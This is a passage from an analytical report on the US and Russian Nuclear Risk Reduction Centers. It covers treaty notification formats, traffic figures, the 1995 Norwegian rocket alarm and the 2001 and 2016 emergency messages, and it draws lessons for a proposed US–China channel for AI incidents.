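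Next, the center had to enter the details in the agreed format and get them cleared. The Moscow center's internal procedures are not public, but in Washington the center's staff prepare outgoing messages and coordinate them with other agencies. For a notification required by treaty, clearance should mean checking facts such as the date and location, because the government has already decided to share them. A wrong date would be dangerous because it would arrive over a trusted line and look authentic.

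The operators could then use the orderwire to confirm that Washington was ready to receive. Moscow's equipment encrypted the page and sent it by satellite. A broken circuit or the wrong key disk could delay the message, but the operators would usually have noticed quickly, and they had a second satellite circuit to try.

The page arrived in Russian because Protocol II requires each center to write in its own language. This lets the sender control the exact wording and the recipient rely on its own translators, but the sender never sees the translation and cannot correct it. Operators do not seem to follow the rule strictly in everyday exchanges, since Time reported in 2023 that Russian messages arrived in a mixture of Russian and "uneven English."

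Finally, the US center had to send the translation to the agencies that needed it. For an INF Treaty message, these were the agencies watching the missiles or planning to inspect them, which would normally have included the On-Site Inspection Agency.

In January 1995, Russia failed to pass on a launch notice that had not gone through a center. Norwegian scientists had told the Russian Foreign Ministry in advance that they planned to launch a research rocket, but for reasons still unknown, the notice never reached the operators of Russia's early-warning system. When the operators detected the rocket, President Boris Yeltsin put Russia's strategic forces on high alert, and he and his military leaders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the equipment used to order a nuclear strike.

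Gottemoeller and Zhukov think it fair to assume that the notice would have reached the right people if Norway had sent it to the Russian center. This is likely, because the center was in the Defense Ministry and routinely handled launch notices. But the center would still have had to alert the early-warning operators, and being in the same ministry did not guarantee that it would.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov suggest measuring how quickly the centers translate routine messages and pass them to other agencies, but they give no such figures. Without them, it is hard to tell whether the link, the translation or the distribution is slowest. The link is unlikely to be the main cause of delay for a short message, since even the original equipment could send one in minutes.

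### Why fixed formats matter

Shortly before the INF Treaty took effect, the two governments worked out the details that Protocol I had left open. In April 1988 the directors of the two centers met in Washington and agreed on message formats and procedures, while US and Soviet experts held talks in Washington, Moscow and Vienna on the practical side of inspections. The two sides settled on more than three dozen formats for the INF Treaty alone, covering such things as the arrival times of inspection teams, lists of inspectors and the movement of missiles.

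A notification in an agreed format is preauthorized, so when a team of inspectors is about to leave, a watch officer fills in the names and the time and sends it. No minister has to consider whether this is a good time to contact Moscow or whether the message might look like a concession. By contrast, the deputy secretary of state personally ordered the ad hoc message that the US center sent on September 11, 2001.

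Formats also help the recipient. A translator who sees the same entries every week knows what each one means, and an officer can easily spot a missing date. The receiving government can decide in advance which agencies need each type of message. When an unexpected message arrives in free text, someone has to work out what it means and who should see it, possibly in the middle of the night.

Officials can write a fixed format only for events they have foreseen, and the format does not ensure that a message is true. The United States and the Soviet Union could check many nuclear notifications with satellites and inspectors, so sending a false one carried some risk of exposure. A fixed format would make an AI notification easier to send quickly, but the recipient might have much less evidence to check it against.

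Gottemoeller and Zhukov propose a special message format for crises, which the receiving system would immediately flag as urgent. Someone would still have to decide to send the message, but its arrival would trigger a response that the receiving government had already planned. That government would have to improvise less than it would after an ad hoc message. The format seems especially suitable for AI incidents, whose details are hard to predict.

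Preauthorization may be difficult for China to accept. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe its government as unaccustomed to routine communication without constant supervision. If officials in Beijing had to approve every message, a Chinese center could be slow to send a warning even with the same equipment and forms as the Russian one. It could still receive warnings promptly if its duty officers had permission to pass them on.

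### The test every two hours

The US and Russian centers test their line every two hours, with a person at each end, which comes to about 4,380 tests a year. According to the US center's figures, the two countries exchanged 2,073 notifications under New START in 2022, roughly half as many.

Without tests, a broken line would look the same as a quiet one. With a test every two hours, a fault should go unnoticed for at most about two hours, and about one hour on average if faults occur at random times. Human contact also shows that someone is awake and able to respond, which an automatic signal would not.

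But a test involves only the operators, so it does not show that a translator would understand an unusual message or that the right agency would read it in time. The centers practice those steps only when they handle real messages.

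## The treaty workload that kept the centers busy

The centers' staff have gotten most of their practice from messages that an agreement required. Between 2017 and 2022, the US center sent and received about 33,000 notifications, according to figures its director gave Gottemoeller and Zhukov. Only 76 were service or miscellaneous messages, the category that would include anything ad hoc. The rest reported events, plans or data specified by a treaty or similar agreement.

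Four agreements between Washington and Moscow created most of the traffic on the original link: the INF Treaty, a 1988 agreement on missile launches, START and New START. A few of the notifications under these agreements warned the other side of an event it might mistake for an attack. Many more updated the record of each country's weapons, so that the other could check whether it was obeying the treaty.

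### The INF Treaty's running inventory

The missiles that the INF Treaty banned had ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Each country gave the other a list of every such missile and launcher it possessed on November 1, 1987. They agreed to update the lists when the treaty took effect and every six months after that, and to report individual changes in between. The treaty's text, published by the Reagan Library (1987), required notifications at these times:

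- at least 30 days before a country began destroying missiles or launchers, with the number and type, the destruction site, the place the intermediate-range missiles were coming from, and the point where the other side's inspectors should enter the country;
- at least 10 days before it destroyed missiles by launching them, which each country could do with up to 100 missiles in the first six months;
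- no later than 48 hours after it had destroyed anything on the list, with the number, type, date and place;
- no later than 48 hours after it had finished moving a missile, with the times and places of departure and arrival, the means of transport, and the missile's position at least once every four days along the way.

A move could take up to 25 days, so Washington might receive the full report 27 days after the missile set off. An analyst could still match the report with satellite pictures and correct the inventory, but it came far too late to reassure anyone who had seen the missile leave its base.

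The treaty also gave each side a reason to report the missiles it destroyed. A missile stopped counting only when its owner had completed the destruction procedures and sent the notification. If the Soviet Union had destroyed a missile without reporting it, that missile would still have counted as the treaty's deadline for destroying them all approached.

Inspectors from the other country confirmed the number and type of missiles immediately before they were destroyed, then watched the destruction. Their team leader and a host-country representative confirmed the result in writing. Both governments also promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or conceal missiles in ways that impeded verification. According to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*, the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles, and the Soviet Union eliminated its last declared SS-20 on May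 11, 1991.

### The 1988 launch agreement

Shultz and Shevardnadze signed the Ballistic Missile Launch Notification Agreement in Moscow on May 31, 1988. A White House text from that day, held by the Reagan Library (1988), reports that the Soviets had accepted the idea only two days earlier. The Soviets could move so fast because both sides had already drafted similar rules in the START negotiations.

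The agreement in FAS's *Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles and Submarine-Launched Ballistic Missiles* (1988) covers every launch of either kind of missile. At least 24 hours beforehand, the launching country must give the planned date, launch area and impact area. The notice stays valid for four days, and the sender need not report a cancellation or a delay within that period.

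Older agreements had left a gap in missile launch notification. According to *Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026), the 1971 agreement required advance notice only if a missile would leave the launching country's territory in the direction of the other party. The 1972 agreement on incidents at sea required warnings to ships and aircraft three to five days before a dangerous activity, but the warnings did not have to identify the danger as a missile. A Soviet test that began and ended on Soviet soil could fall outside both rules, although American sensors might well detect it.

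Launch notices probably do more to prevent a misreading than any other notification the centers carry, because they arrive before the event and concern something that could alarm an early-warning officer. They also reveal little. For a submarine launch, the sender has to name only a quarter of the ocean or a body of water such as a sea or bay, and can decide how large to draw the impact area.

Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements on launch notices have lasted, while broader and more intrusive schemes have often failed. The United States and Russia tried to set up a joint center for exchanging launch data and a more demanding system of notices before and after launches. Both efforts failed because of mistrust and disputes over missile defense. The 1988 agreement survived the same mistrust and disputes, which supports the case for starting small.

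China has had a launch notification agreement with Russia since 2009 but has resisted one with the United States, citing operational security and concerns about intelligence gathering. In 2024 it nevertheless notified "relevant countries," including the United States, before it tested an intercontinental missile over the Pacific. Beijing can therefore notify Washington when it chooses, but it has not committed to doing so.

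### START and New START

The INF Treaty's reporting shrank as the missiles disappeared. START allowed each country to keep thousands of long-range weapons, so its reporting had to follow those weapons for as long as the treaty lasted. FAS's *Protocol on Notifications* gives the rules, which set a general deadline of five days for reporting any change to the inventory. They set different deadlines for weapons on the move and for new construction:

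| Event | Deadline under START |
|---|---|
| Relocation of a mobile missile on its launcher | At least 24 hours before departure, and again within 48 hours after arrival |
| Dispersal of mobile missiles in an exercise | Within 18 hours after it begins, and again within 8 hours after it ends |
| Visit by a heavy bomber to another listed base | Within 8 hours after the visit has lasted 24 hours |
| Construction of a new missile silo | Within 5 days after digging begins |

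The rule for dispersals was poorly suited to preventing alarm. Missile units might leave their bases for an exercise or to survive an expected attack, and American analysts could have spent most of a day unsure which it was before a notice was due. The rule was more useful for counting weapons afterwards, because the final report had to state how many launchers had not returned and where they were.

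START also had a format for reporting accidents. If a country lost a missile or another listed item in an accident, it had five days to report the approximate or assumed location, the assumed date, and the circumstances if it knew them. This is closer to an AI incident report than anything else in the treaty, since the event was unplanned and the sender might not yet understand it. The format therefore allowed estimates and gaps. But its purpose was to correct an inventory, and five days would be far too long if a dangerous event were still under way. The 1971 agreement already required immediate notice in the most urgent case, an unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, and provided for use of the hotline.

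New START kept the same basic method. Its annex on notifications, published by the U.S. Department of Defense, contains a numbered format for each type of notification. Each notification also has its own reference number. For example, "RNC/SOA 19-0412/21" would be the 412th notification that Russia sent under the treaty in 2019, in format 21. Because the numbers ran in sequence, an officer who received number 412 right after number 410 would know that number 411 was missing.

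If a notification was unclear, the recipient could request clarification, and the sender had to respond. If no format suited the information, the sender could use a general message or take the problem to the commission the two governments had set up to oversee the treaty. These options let the centers handle some surprises, although the treaty still determined most of what they sent.

### One missile from factory to scrap

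Suppose that a Russian factory finished a solid-fueled intercontinental missile in 2011, soon after New START took effect, and that Russia had to scrap it in 2019 because of a defect. The missile would have had a unique identifier, much like a car's serial number, which Russia had to include in its reports. Over those eight years the Russian center would have sent at least these messages about it:

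| Event | Format | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The missile leaves the factory | 9, exit from a production facility | At least 48 hours before |
| It reaches a base | 3, change in data | Within 5 days after |
| Soldiers load it into a launcher | 3, change in data | Within 5 days after |
| Soldiers remove it from the launcher | 3, change in data | Within 5 days after |
| It reaches the destruction site | 3, change in data | Within 5 days after |
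| Russia schedules its destruction | 21, intent to eliminate | At least 30 days before work begins |
| Work begins | 22, initiation | Within 5 days after |
| Work ends | 23, completion | Within 5 days after |

The missile would also have been counted in about 16 half-yearly updates. Russia could report several missiles in one message, so a regiment with nine missiles would not necessarily have generated nine times as many messages.

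American analysts learned where and when to look from the notice of the missile's departure from the factory. They had at least 48 hours to arrange for satellites to observe the site. If they saw a missile leave without a notice, or received a notice and saw nothing leave, they would have had a specific discrepancy to ask about.

Once the missile was at its base, American inspectors could check the record there. The US center had to send a format 33 message announcing the inspection at least 32 hours before the team arrived in Russia. The message gave the team's point of entry but not the base it intended to visit. The team leader named the base only after landing, in a written notice to the Russian escorts, so Russia had little time to rearrange anything. At the base, the inspectors could compare the number and type of missiles with the declared data and check identifiers.

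When Russia scrapped the missile, it could burn out the fuel in the first stage and then cut a hole at least a meter wide in the empty casing, or cut the casing in two. It had to leave the remains in the open for 60 days so that satellites could photograph them. During the first 30 days, American inspectors could also examine them in person. The completion notice gave the date and could include the coordinates of the viewing site. It also referred to earlier notifications, so an analyst in Washington could trace the missile's history.

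Each message therefore contained a claim that the other side had some way to test, and inspectors and satellites gave each government a reason to believe the declarations sent through the centers. The system was much weaker against a missile that Russia had never declared, because such a missile would have generated no messages. Only satellites or other intelligence could have revealed it.

### How the traffic grew

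By the end of 1988 the US center had exchanged 1,800 treaty messages with its Soviet counterpart, and the U.S. Department of State reports that almost all of them concerned the INF Treaty. The treaty had been in force for seven months, so the centers exchanged an average of about eight messages a day.

At the center's tenth anniversary in 1998, Acting Assistant Secretary of State Eric Newsom put the total at 15,000 notifications, sent and received under nearly 20 agreements. That averages 1,500 a year, below the pace of 1988, so traffic did not climb steadily through the first decade. It probably fell after 1991, when the two countries had finished destroying their INF missiles, and rose again after START took effect in December 1994. The State Department credits START with a "dramatic increase" in messages.

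New START generated more than 1,800 notifications by the end of 2011, its first year. By early 2023, when Russia suspended its participation, the two offices had handled more than 25,000, an average of about 2,100 a year, or nearly six a day, over 12 years.

### Conventional forces, chemical weapons and rockets

In November 1991 the US center began handling messages for a much larger group of countries as well, when it joined the communications network of what is now the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which covers North America, Europe and Central Asia. According to the State Department, the center's expertise and reliability made it a good partner for the new network. Governments therefore already had an office that worked well when they took on new duties, which may have made those duties easier to accept.

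Two agreements account for most of the European traffic. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) of 1990 limited tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other non-nuclear weapons, and required its members to report what they had. Members of the Vienna Document, also from 1990 and updated several times since, exchange information about their forces and military activities and accept inspections and visits, but the document doesn't limit their weapons. The center later added messages about Open Skies flights, in which countries photographed each other's territory from unarmed aircraft.

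In 1997 the center began sending and receiving notifications under the Chemical Weapons Convention, its first notification system to reach beyond Europe. By 2007 the workload covered roughly a dozen treaties and measures, according to a joint US–Russian statement, the U.S. State Department's *Statement on the 20th Anniversary of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center* (2007). The statement also says that other members of these agreements had set up similar offices.

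Since 2010 the US center has also sent launch notices under the Hague Code of Conduct, a voluntary agreement on ballistic missiles and space rockets. Its first notice announced the next day's launch of the space shuttle *Atlantis*. The notices cover military missile launches and commercial launches licensed by the Federal Aviation Administration. They show that a government center can routinely report what private companies are about to do, which is a useful precedent for AI. But a rocket company must get a license before it launches, so the government learns of the plan in advance. An AI center would need a comparable way to get information from AI companies.

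The center changed its name in 2021 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 34, which confirmed its wider role. Nearly three-quarters of the notifications the center received that year concerned conventional forces in Europe.

### Why Washington receives more than it sends

The table below groups the US center's figures by agreement. Each cell gives the number of notifications received, then the number sent. The table omits cyber notifications, which numbered only 26 in the six years.

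| Year | New START | CFE and Vienna Document | Open Skies | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1,035 / 1,172 | 2,744 / 90 | 921 / 80 | 76 / 140 | 4,776 / 1,482 |
| 2018 | 941 / 1,479 | 2,854 / 88 | 582 / 65 | 84 / 144 | 4,461 / 1,776 |
| 2019 | 854 / 1,514 | 2,859 / 83 | 915 / 89 | 99 / 147 | 4,727 / 1,833 |
| 2020 | 825 / 1,295 | 2,009 / 72 | 533 / 45 | 138 / 139 | 3,505 / 1,551 |
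| 2021 | 677 / 1,027 | 2,144 / 57 | none | 124 / 139 | 2,945 / 1,223 |
| 2022 | 891 / 1,182 | 2,405 / 91 | none | 161 / 246 | 3,457 / 1,519 |

In 2022, New START accounted for 78% of the notifications the center sent but only 26% of those it received. The difference comes mainly from reports on conventional forces in Europe, which many countries send to all the other members, so each receives far more than it sends. The Vienna Document, for example, applies to the OSCE's 57 participating states. If they all sent the same number of reports to everyone else, each would receive 56 for every one it sent. In 2022 the United States received 1,561 and sent 36, or about 43 to 1.

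New START had only two members, so the numbers of notifications sent and received are much closer. The United States still sent more than it received in all six years. American bombers may be part of the reason, because each time one visited another location for more than 24 hours, the United States had to send one notification when the visit passed 24 hours and another when it ended.

An AI channel between Washington and Beijing would have only two members, like New START. The nearly 5,000 notifications that the US center handled in 2022 are therefore a poor guide to how busy an AI center might be. The 2,073 under New START are a better comparison, but even that number depended on two large arsenals in which every significant change required a report.

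### What the traffic depended on

The INF Treaty is the clearest evidence that treaty duties created the centers' routine. It generated almost all of the 1,800 messages in 1988 but only 12 in 2017. The treaty was still in force in 2017, but the missiles were long gone and inspections had ended in 2001. The two sides exchanged their last two INF notifications in 2019. The treaty lapsed on August 2 of that year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). The centers still had the staff, the line and the formats, but no longer had anything to report under that treaty. Open Skies messages also stopped after the United States left that treaty in November 2020.

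A duty to notify can also keep messages moving when nothing happens. Under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits the size of underground nuclear tests, Washington and Moscow each sent seven notifications every year from 2017 to 2022. Neither announced a nuclear test in those years, so at least some of these messages presumably confirmed that there was nothing to report. They still gave the staff practice, and a missing one would have stood out.

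It is harder to connect the traffic with lower risk. The number of INF notifications fell as the two countries destroyed the missiles, so in that case less traffic accompanied less danger. The number that the United States sent under New START rose by 29% between 2017 and 2019, but its forces may simply have moved more often or undergone more maintenance. Most notifications helped to verify limits on weapons, which may reduce risk in the long run. Relatively few warned of something that might look like an attack, and the published figures do not list launch notices between the two countries separately.

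Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that the counts give at least some sense of how predictable, reliable and timely the centers are. The steady totals support the claim of predictability, but they provide no evidence about timeliness, since a center could send 2,000 notifications a year and still send the most important one late.

The Vienna Document, which is politically but not legally binding, produced more of the US center's incoming notifications in 2022 than any treaty did. Its members had agreed in detail on what to report and when, and they expected to hear from each other. Washington and Beijing could therefore give an AI channel regular traffic without a treaty, but they would need similarly precise commitments. The one-sentence promise they made in September 2026 does not specify any notifications for duty officers to send.

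## Messages outside the treaties: emergencies and cyber incidents

When no treaty requires a message, someone in government has to decide to send one, and this has seldom happened. The U.S. Department of State calls these "goodwill messages" and treats them as an auxiliary use of the link. Most of the public evidence of them comes from one message in 2001 and a short exchange about hacking in 2016.

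### The message of September 11, 2001

After the September 11 attacks, the United States put its forces on DEFCON 3, the middle of its five alert levels. Russian officers who detected the change might have suspected preparations for an attack on Russia. The US military could not easily explain the alert because its link to the Russian military, located in the Pentagon, had gone down. Time magazine attributes the failure to the plane crash there.

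Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage had the center send its Russian counterpart a two-sentence message instead. The first sentence gave the new alert level, and the second read, "This is not directed at Russia, this is due to current emergency situations." A framed printout of the message hangs in the US center's office, which suggests how unusual it was.

The message suited the center. It described what the sender's own forces were doing, as most notifications do, and the United States had good reason to want Russia to believe it. It also went straight to the Russian Defense Ministry, where an American alert was most likely to cause concern. The line was already staffed and tested, so nobody had to set one up that morning.

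The center's location also helped. Armitage could give the order within his own department, and the attack on the Pentagon did not affect the center's equipment. If the Pentagon had agreed to house the center in 1987, the attack might have cut both links at once. A backup channel is more useful if it is in a different building from the channel it backs up.

The message's effect is harder to judge. *Time* describes the center's line as the only one to Moscow still working, but the two presidents were also in touch. Vladimir Putin was the first national leader to call George W. Bush. The next day, the US ambassador in Moscow, Alexander Vershbow, told reporters that Putin had offered help and spoken of a common enemy, according to International Information Programs' *Vershbow Says U.S. Pleased by Response of Russian Government* (2001).

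Gottemoeller and Zhukov mention Putin's call right after the message but give no time for either, so the call is not evidence that the message worked. Putin could also have learned the reason for the alert from television. The message may have mattered more further down the chain of command. Officers tracking American bombers do not immediately learn from a conversation between presidents how to interpret an alert, but they might from a written message to their ministry.

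### The Norwegian notice of January 1995

Gottemoeller and Zhukov contrast the 2001 message with a 1995 case in which a Norwegian research rocket alarmed Russia after the launch notice got lost between Russia's Foreign Ministry and its Defense Ministry. They claim that sending the notice to the Russian center would have averted the alarm, which is plausible because it would have avoided that handover. But nobody has explained why the notice got lost. If officials lost it because they did not think a research rocket was important, staff at the center could have made the same mistake.

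Norway's procedures for research rockets did not involve the Russian center, so the two governments would have had to change them before Norway could send its notice there. To see the need for that change, someone would have had to foresee that a scientific launch could look like an attack. Even the 1988 US–Soviet launch agreement would not have required notice of a similar American research rocket, because it covered only intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles.

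Norway had followed the procedure and had no way of knowing that its notice had not reached the early-warning staff. A receipt from the Foreign Ministry would not have helped, because it would only have shown that the notice had reached the first office. Confirmation from the early-warning staff would have been much more useful. The same applies to a notice sent through a center.

It is uncertain how close the alarm came to causing a nuclear war. Gottemoeller and Zhukov call it "perhaps" one of the closest calls yet. They cite a 1999 book by Peter Vincent Pry, *War Scare*, and a web page from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, for the details. Neither source is a Russian record of what Yeltsin and his commanders discussed.

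The known facts also support a less alarming interpretation. Warning systems exist to bring suspicious launches to the leader's attention, and when this one did, Yeltsin and his commanders waited rather than ordering a strike. A single rocket was weak evidence of an American attack, which would presumably have involved many missiles, though Russian officers might have feared that one missile would come first to disable their radars. Either way, the lost notice was a serious failure, because Russia's leaders had only minutes to work out what Norway had already told their government.

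### The cyber measures of 2013

In June 2013 the United States and Russia gave the centers a job that had little to do with weapons treaties. Obama and Putin (2013), in *Joint Statement by President Barack Obama and President Vladimir V. Putin*, authorized the centers to carry urgent messages that could keep a computer security incident from causing a conflict. They announced two other channels at the same time. A fact sheet, the White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security*, explains how the work was to be divided:

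| Channel | Who communicates | What for |
|---|---|---|
| Technical contacts | The two governments' computer emergency response teams | Regular exchange of data on malware that appears to come from the other country |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers | Watch officers, who pass inquiries to the responsible agencies | Formal inquiries about incidents "of national concern" |
| Secure voice line | The White House cybersecurity coordinator and the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council | Managing a crisis that a cyber incident has caused |

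The voice line was to be part of the existing hotline system. Journalists and Senate investigators later called the centers' link a "cyber hotline", which has caused some confusion. The United States used the centers to contact Russia about election hacking in 2016.

Most of the centers' nuclear messages report the sender's own actions, such as a missile launch, so the sender knows the facts and only needs the recipient to believe them. A government that asks about a cyber break-in needs the recipient to investigate and answer honestly, but the recipient may not know who was responsible, or may have ordered the break-in. This makes the 2013 measures a closer precedent for an AI incident channel than the missile notifications are.

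Neither the joint statement nor the fact sheet defines an incident of national concern or sets a deadline for a reply. The two governments also planned a working group on cyber threats, which would start within a month, meet regularly, and could have settled these details. The centers' cyber channel carried no messages for more than three years. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* dates its first use to 2016, although Gottemoeller and Zhukov write that the two countries began exchanging cyber notifications in 2013.

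The line still worked in 2016, presumably because treaty messages kept it in use. But the officials who had to write and answer cyber inquiries had no practice doing so through the centers.

### The exchange over the 2016 election

US intelligence agencies concluded that Russia had hacked Democratic Party organizations and released stolen emails to influence the 2016 presidential election. Russia has always denied this. By October, US officials had also seen hackers scanning the election systems of several states, often from servers belonging to a Russian company.

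The Obama administration warned the Russian government at least five times before the vote. Obama confronted Putin in person on September 5, and National Security Advisor Susan Rice gave the Russian ambassador a written message for Putin on October 7. The last warning went through the centers on October 31. Election Law Blog, quoting the New York Times, reports that the White House later confirmed that it had contacted Russia eight days before the election about malicious activity aimed at state election systems.

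Rice told the Senate committee that she did not consider using the centers escalatory. Russian officials had often complained that Washington did not send its messages through standard official channels, and using the centers was a way to address that complaint. The administration believed Obama had already delivered the real warning in September. Unlike the 2001 message, which gave the Russian military information it needed, this one mostly repeated an accusation Putin had already heard and rejected.

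The committee's account is the most reliable because it obtained the State Department's records of the exchange. It found that the first US message referred to the scanning and to an October 7 public statement in which US agencies blamed the Russian government for the stolen emails. *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016), a post on the blog Electrospaces, summarizes further details that anonymous officials gave NBC News. In the message, the US reportedly warned that international law, including the law of armed conflict, applied in cyberspace. One senior intelligence official called the message "muddled" because it drew no clear line and named no consequences.

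The blog post also argues, partly correctly, that the channel was meant for technical information about intrusions, not warnings. The White House fact sheet allowed formal inquiries, and the message could pass as one. But a government has less reason to treat a request for an explanation as a genuine question when the same message threatens it.

The committee knew of eight messages, four from each side, and only three were substantive. The United States followed its first message with more technical information about the hacking. Russia denied any connection to the hacking and said some of the same activity had affected Russia too.

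Oleg Khramov, deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, later gave Russia's account of two American requests in The Moscow Times' *Russia Reveals U.S. Appeals for Help in Election Hacking Investigation* (2017). He called the first vague and said it repeated press reports. The second, in early 2017, gave specific internet addresses and evidence of an attack. He claimed that Russia had answered exhaustively and that Washington had not followed up.

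If Khramov's dates are right, the United States did not send the details an investigator would need until after the election. American officials may have hesitated to reveal how they had tracked the hackers. A government that reports an AI incident could face the same choice between giving the other side enough detail to act on and protecting its sources.

Russia's answer came from the Federal Security Service (FSB), the country's domestic security agency. In The Moscow Times' *Russia Is Ready to Publish Correspondence on Alleged U.S. Election 'Interference'* (2018), Nikolai Murashov of the FSB's computer incident center said his staff had analyzed the American data and replied fully before Donald Trump's inauguration. The Associated Press reports that Murashov dated the first US request to October 31, so the full reply could have taken as long as 81 days. Russia had sent at least one noncommittal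 reply by December 19, when NBC's sources described it.

On December 29 the United States imposed sanctions on the FSB and on Russian military intelligence, the GRU, over the interference. The GRU belongs to the Defense Ministry, which also runs the Russian center. Washington had therefore sent its inquiry to the GRU's parent ministry and received the answer from the FSB, so the answer could not have been credible even if the watch officers in Moscow were honest.

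Russian hacking continued through Election Day, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence. Days before the vote, GRU hackers sent more than 100 emails carrying malware to election officials and organizations in Florida. Rice still thought the warnings had deterred Russia somewhat, and her deputy, Avril Haines, believed that Obama's warning had stopped Russia from manipulating the vote itself. The committee concluded that the warnings "may or may not" have restrained Russia. If they did, the effect of the centers' message cannot be separated from that of the four earlier warnings.

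When the United States announced the sanctions, it also expelled 35 Russian officials and closed two Russian compounds. The State Department said the expulsions were a response to the harassment of American diplomats. The channel did not help settle the dispute, but if Khramov is right about the second request, the two governments kept using it to exchange messages about the hacking after these measures.

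The two governments then argued about whether to publish the correspondence. Messages through the centers are confidential, but American officials had described this one to NBC within seven weeks. Murashov offered in 2018 to publish the whole exchange if Washington agreed, and Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov repeated the offer in December 2019. The Moscow Times (2019) reported his claim that the messages would clear Russia and that the United States had blocked their release. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo rejected the idea of publishing them, according to RFE/RL.

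UAWire's *Russian Foreign Minister complains about U.S. reluctance to cooperate on cybersecurity* reports that Lavrov also claimed Washington had refused to use the centers to exchange evidence, though he called them trustworthy and professional. His claim is hard to reconcile with the Senate committee's finding that the United States sent technical information through them. Outsiders cannot check whether that information was adequate or whether Russia's answers were as thorough as its officials claim. Confidentiality may have made both governments more willing to write to each other, but it also let each describe the exchange afterwards as it liked.

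### The SolarWinds notice

Gottemoeller and Zhukov, who interviewed the US center's director, report that in 2020 the center sent a cyber notification about the SolarWinds hack to partners in the OSCE, the European security organization. Hackers had tampered with software from SolarWinds, a Texas company, and used it to break into US government agencies and private companies. The US government later attributed the operation to Russian foreign intelligence. The notification was the first use of a system for telling OSCE members who was behind a cyberattack.

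Such a notice can be useful even if the attacker denies everything. Other governments may have the same software on their own networks and can look for the intruders without Russia's help. But the notice does not clear up a misunderstanding between the attacker and the victim. Russia is also an OSCE member, but Gottemoeller and Zhukov do not mention whether it received the notice.

An AI channel with only two members could not warn other countries in this way. Washington and Beijing would have to do so separately.

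Cyber messages have remained rare. Between 2017 and 2022 they made up fewer than one in a thousand of the US center's notifications, counting those exchanged with Russia and those under the OSCE system. The centers could carry cyber messages throughout those years, but no agreement required regular ones.

### Whether the centers reduced risk

Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that the centers have been effective in minimizing the risk of miscalculation and misunderstanding because they handle treaty messages predictably, reliably and promptly. They add that governments can trust where the messages come from, which matters more as disinformation spreads. An officer who has received thousands of ordinary messages through a center has good reason to take a surprising one seriously.

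The emergency cases support only part of this argument. The 2001 message is good evidence of reliability, because the center's line worked when the military's did not. It is not evidence of timeliness, because none of the accounts records how long the message took to reach anyone who needed it. The 2016 exchange was slow, but probably because of the governments rather than the line. Neither message was routine, so they provide little evidence of predictability, which is mainly a quality of routine traffic.

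These qualities also describe how well the centers deliver messages, not how much safer the messages make anyone. Gottemoeller and Zhukov acknowledge that any reduction in risk depends on who reads the messages and how those people react.

They rely on two episodes, only one of which involved a center. The other, the Norwegian rocket, is their example of what can happen without one. The comparison is weak because the two cases differ in many ways besides the channel. Norway's notice was about an obscure scientific launch, while the American message followed attacks that the whole world had seen, and Putin was already offering to help. Russia might well have stayed calm in 2001 without any message. Even with a center, a notice in 1995 might have failed to reach the right people.

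The centers may be useful despite the small number of cases. If a notification keeps an officer from misreading a missile test, there is no incident to write about. But that also means nobody can count the crises that the centers prevented.

The absence of nuclear war is also weak evidence that the centers work. No government had used a nuclear weapon in the 42 years before the 1987 agreement, and deterrence, the end of the Cold War and luck could also explain why none has used one since the centers opened. According to a 2023 National Academies report cited by Gottemoeller and Zhukov, nuclear risk is hard to measure because nuclear use is extremely rare and the risk depends on what leaders perceive and intend.

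Another objection is that the greatest danger may come from deliberate threats. Gottemoeller and Zhukov ask whether Russia's manipulation of nuclear risk means that risk reduction as a whole has failed. They cite Heather Williams's article "What We Got Wrong about Nuclear Risk Reduction" (The Hill, May 2022), published three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They answer that the centers were never designed to handle deliberate threats.

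That is a fair defense of the centers' design, but it concedes a lot. A leader who makes nuclear threats benefits from uncertainty about what he will do, so he has no reason to send a message that removes it. When Putin announced a "special duty regime" for his nuclear forces in 2022, the United States postponed a missile test and left its own alert level unchanged. Neither step required the center. The 2016 exchange had a similar limit. US intelligence agencies had concluded that the Russian government ordered the hacking, and if they were right, there was no misunderstanding for an inquiry to clear up.

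There is also little public evidence that the centers have done harm. In 1983 the Pentagon feared that Moscow would use a center to plant false information. Russia's 2016 denial is the closest known case, but it did not mislead Washington, which imposed sanctions anyway.

A more modest argument for the centers is that a small staff and a tested line cost very little compared with the damage that even one misread alert between nuclear powers could do. The 2001 message shows that a government can use such a line on short notice to explain its own conduct, provided that it wants to be understood. This is a good reason to keep the centers open, but it does not establish Gottemoeller and Zhukov's claim that they have minimized the risk of miscalculation.

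## Whether standing channels stay open when relations break down

An emergency channel has to work when the two governments are barely talking. The line between Washington and Moscow stayed open after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, although most of its traffic has since stopped. The lines between Washington and Beijing have often failed during much smaller disputes.

### Washington and Moscow after the invasion

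Russia's invasion of Ukraine did not interrupt the reports on nuclear weapons that New START required, even though the United States was arming Ukraine. The two centers exchanged 22% more notifications under the treaty in 2022 than in 2021, and Russia sent almost a third more. Gottemoeller and Zhukov believe that these messages helped clear up possible misperceptions about nuclear force movements, but they give no example.

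Russian President Vladimir Putin ended this in February 2023, when he suspended Russia's participation in New START without formally withdrawing. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, Moscow made its return conditional on an end to American support for Ukraine's defense. *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* (2026), from the Russian state news agency TASS, gives a different reason, that Moscow first wanted to work out how the British and French arsenals would count. Neither reason concerned how well the centers worked.

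The United States kept sending its notifications until June 2023, hoping Russia would resume. Russia did not, and the United States stopped too. Both countries said they would still respect the treaty's main limits.

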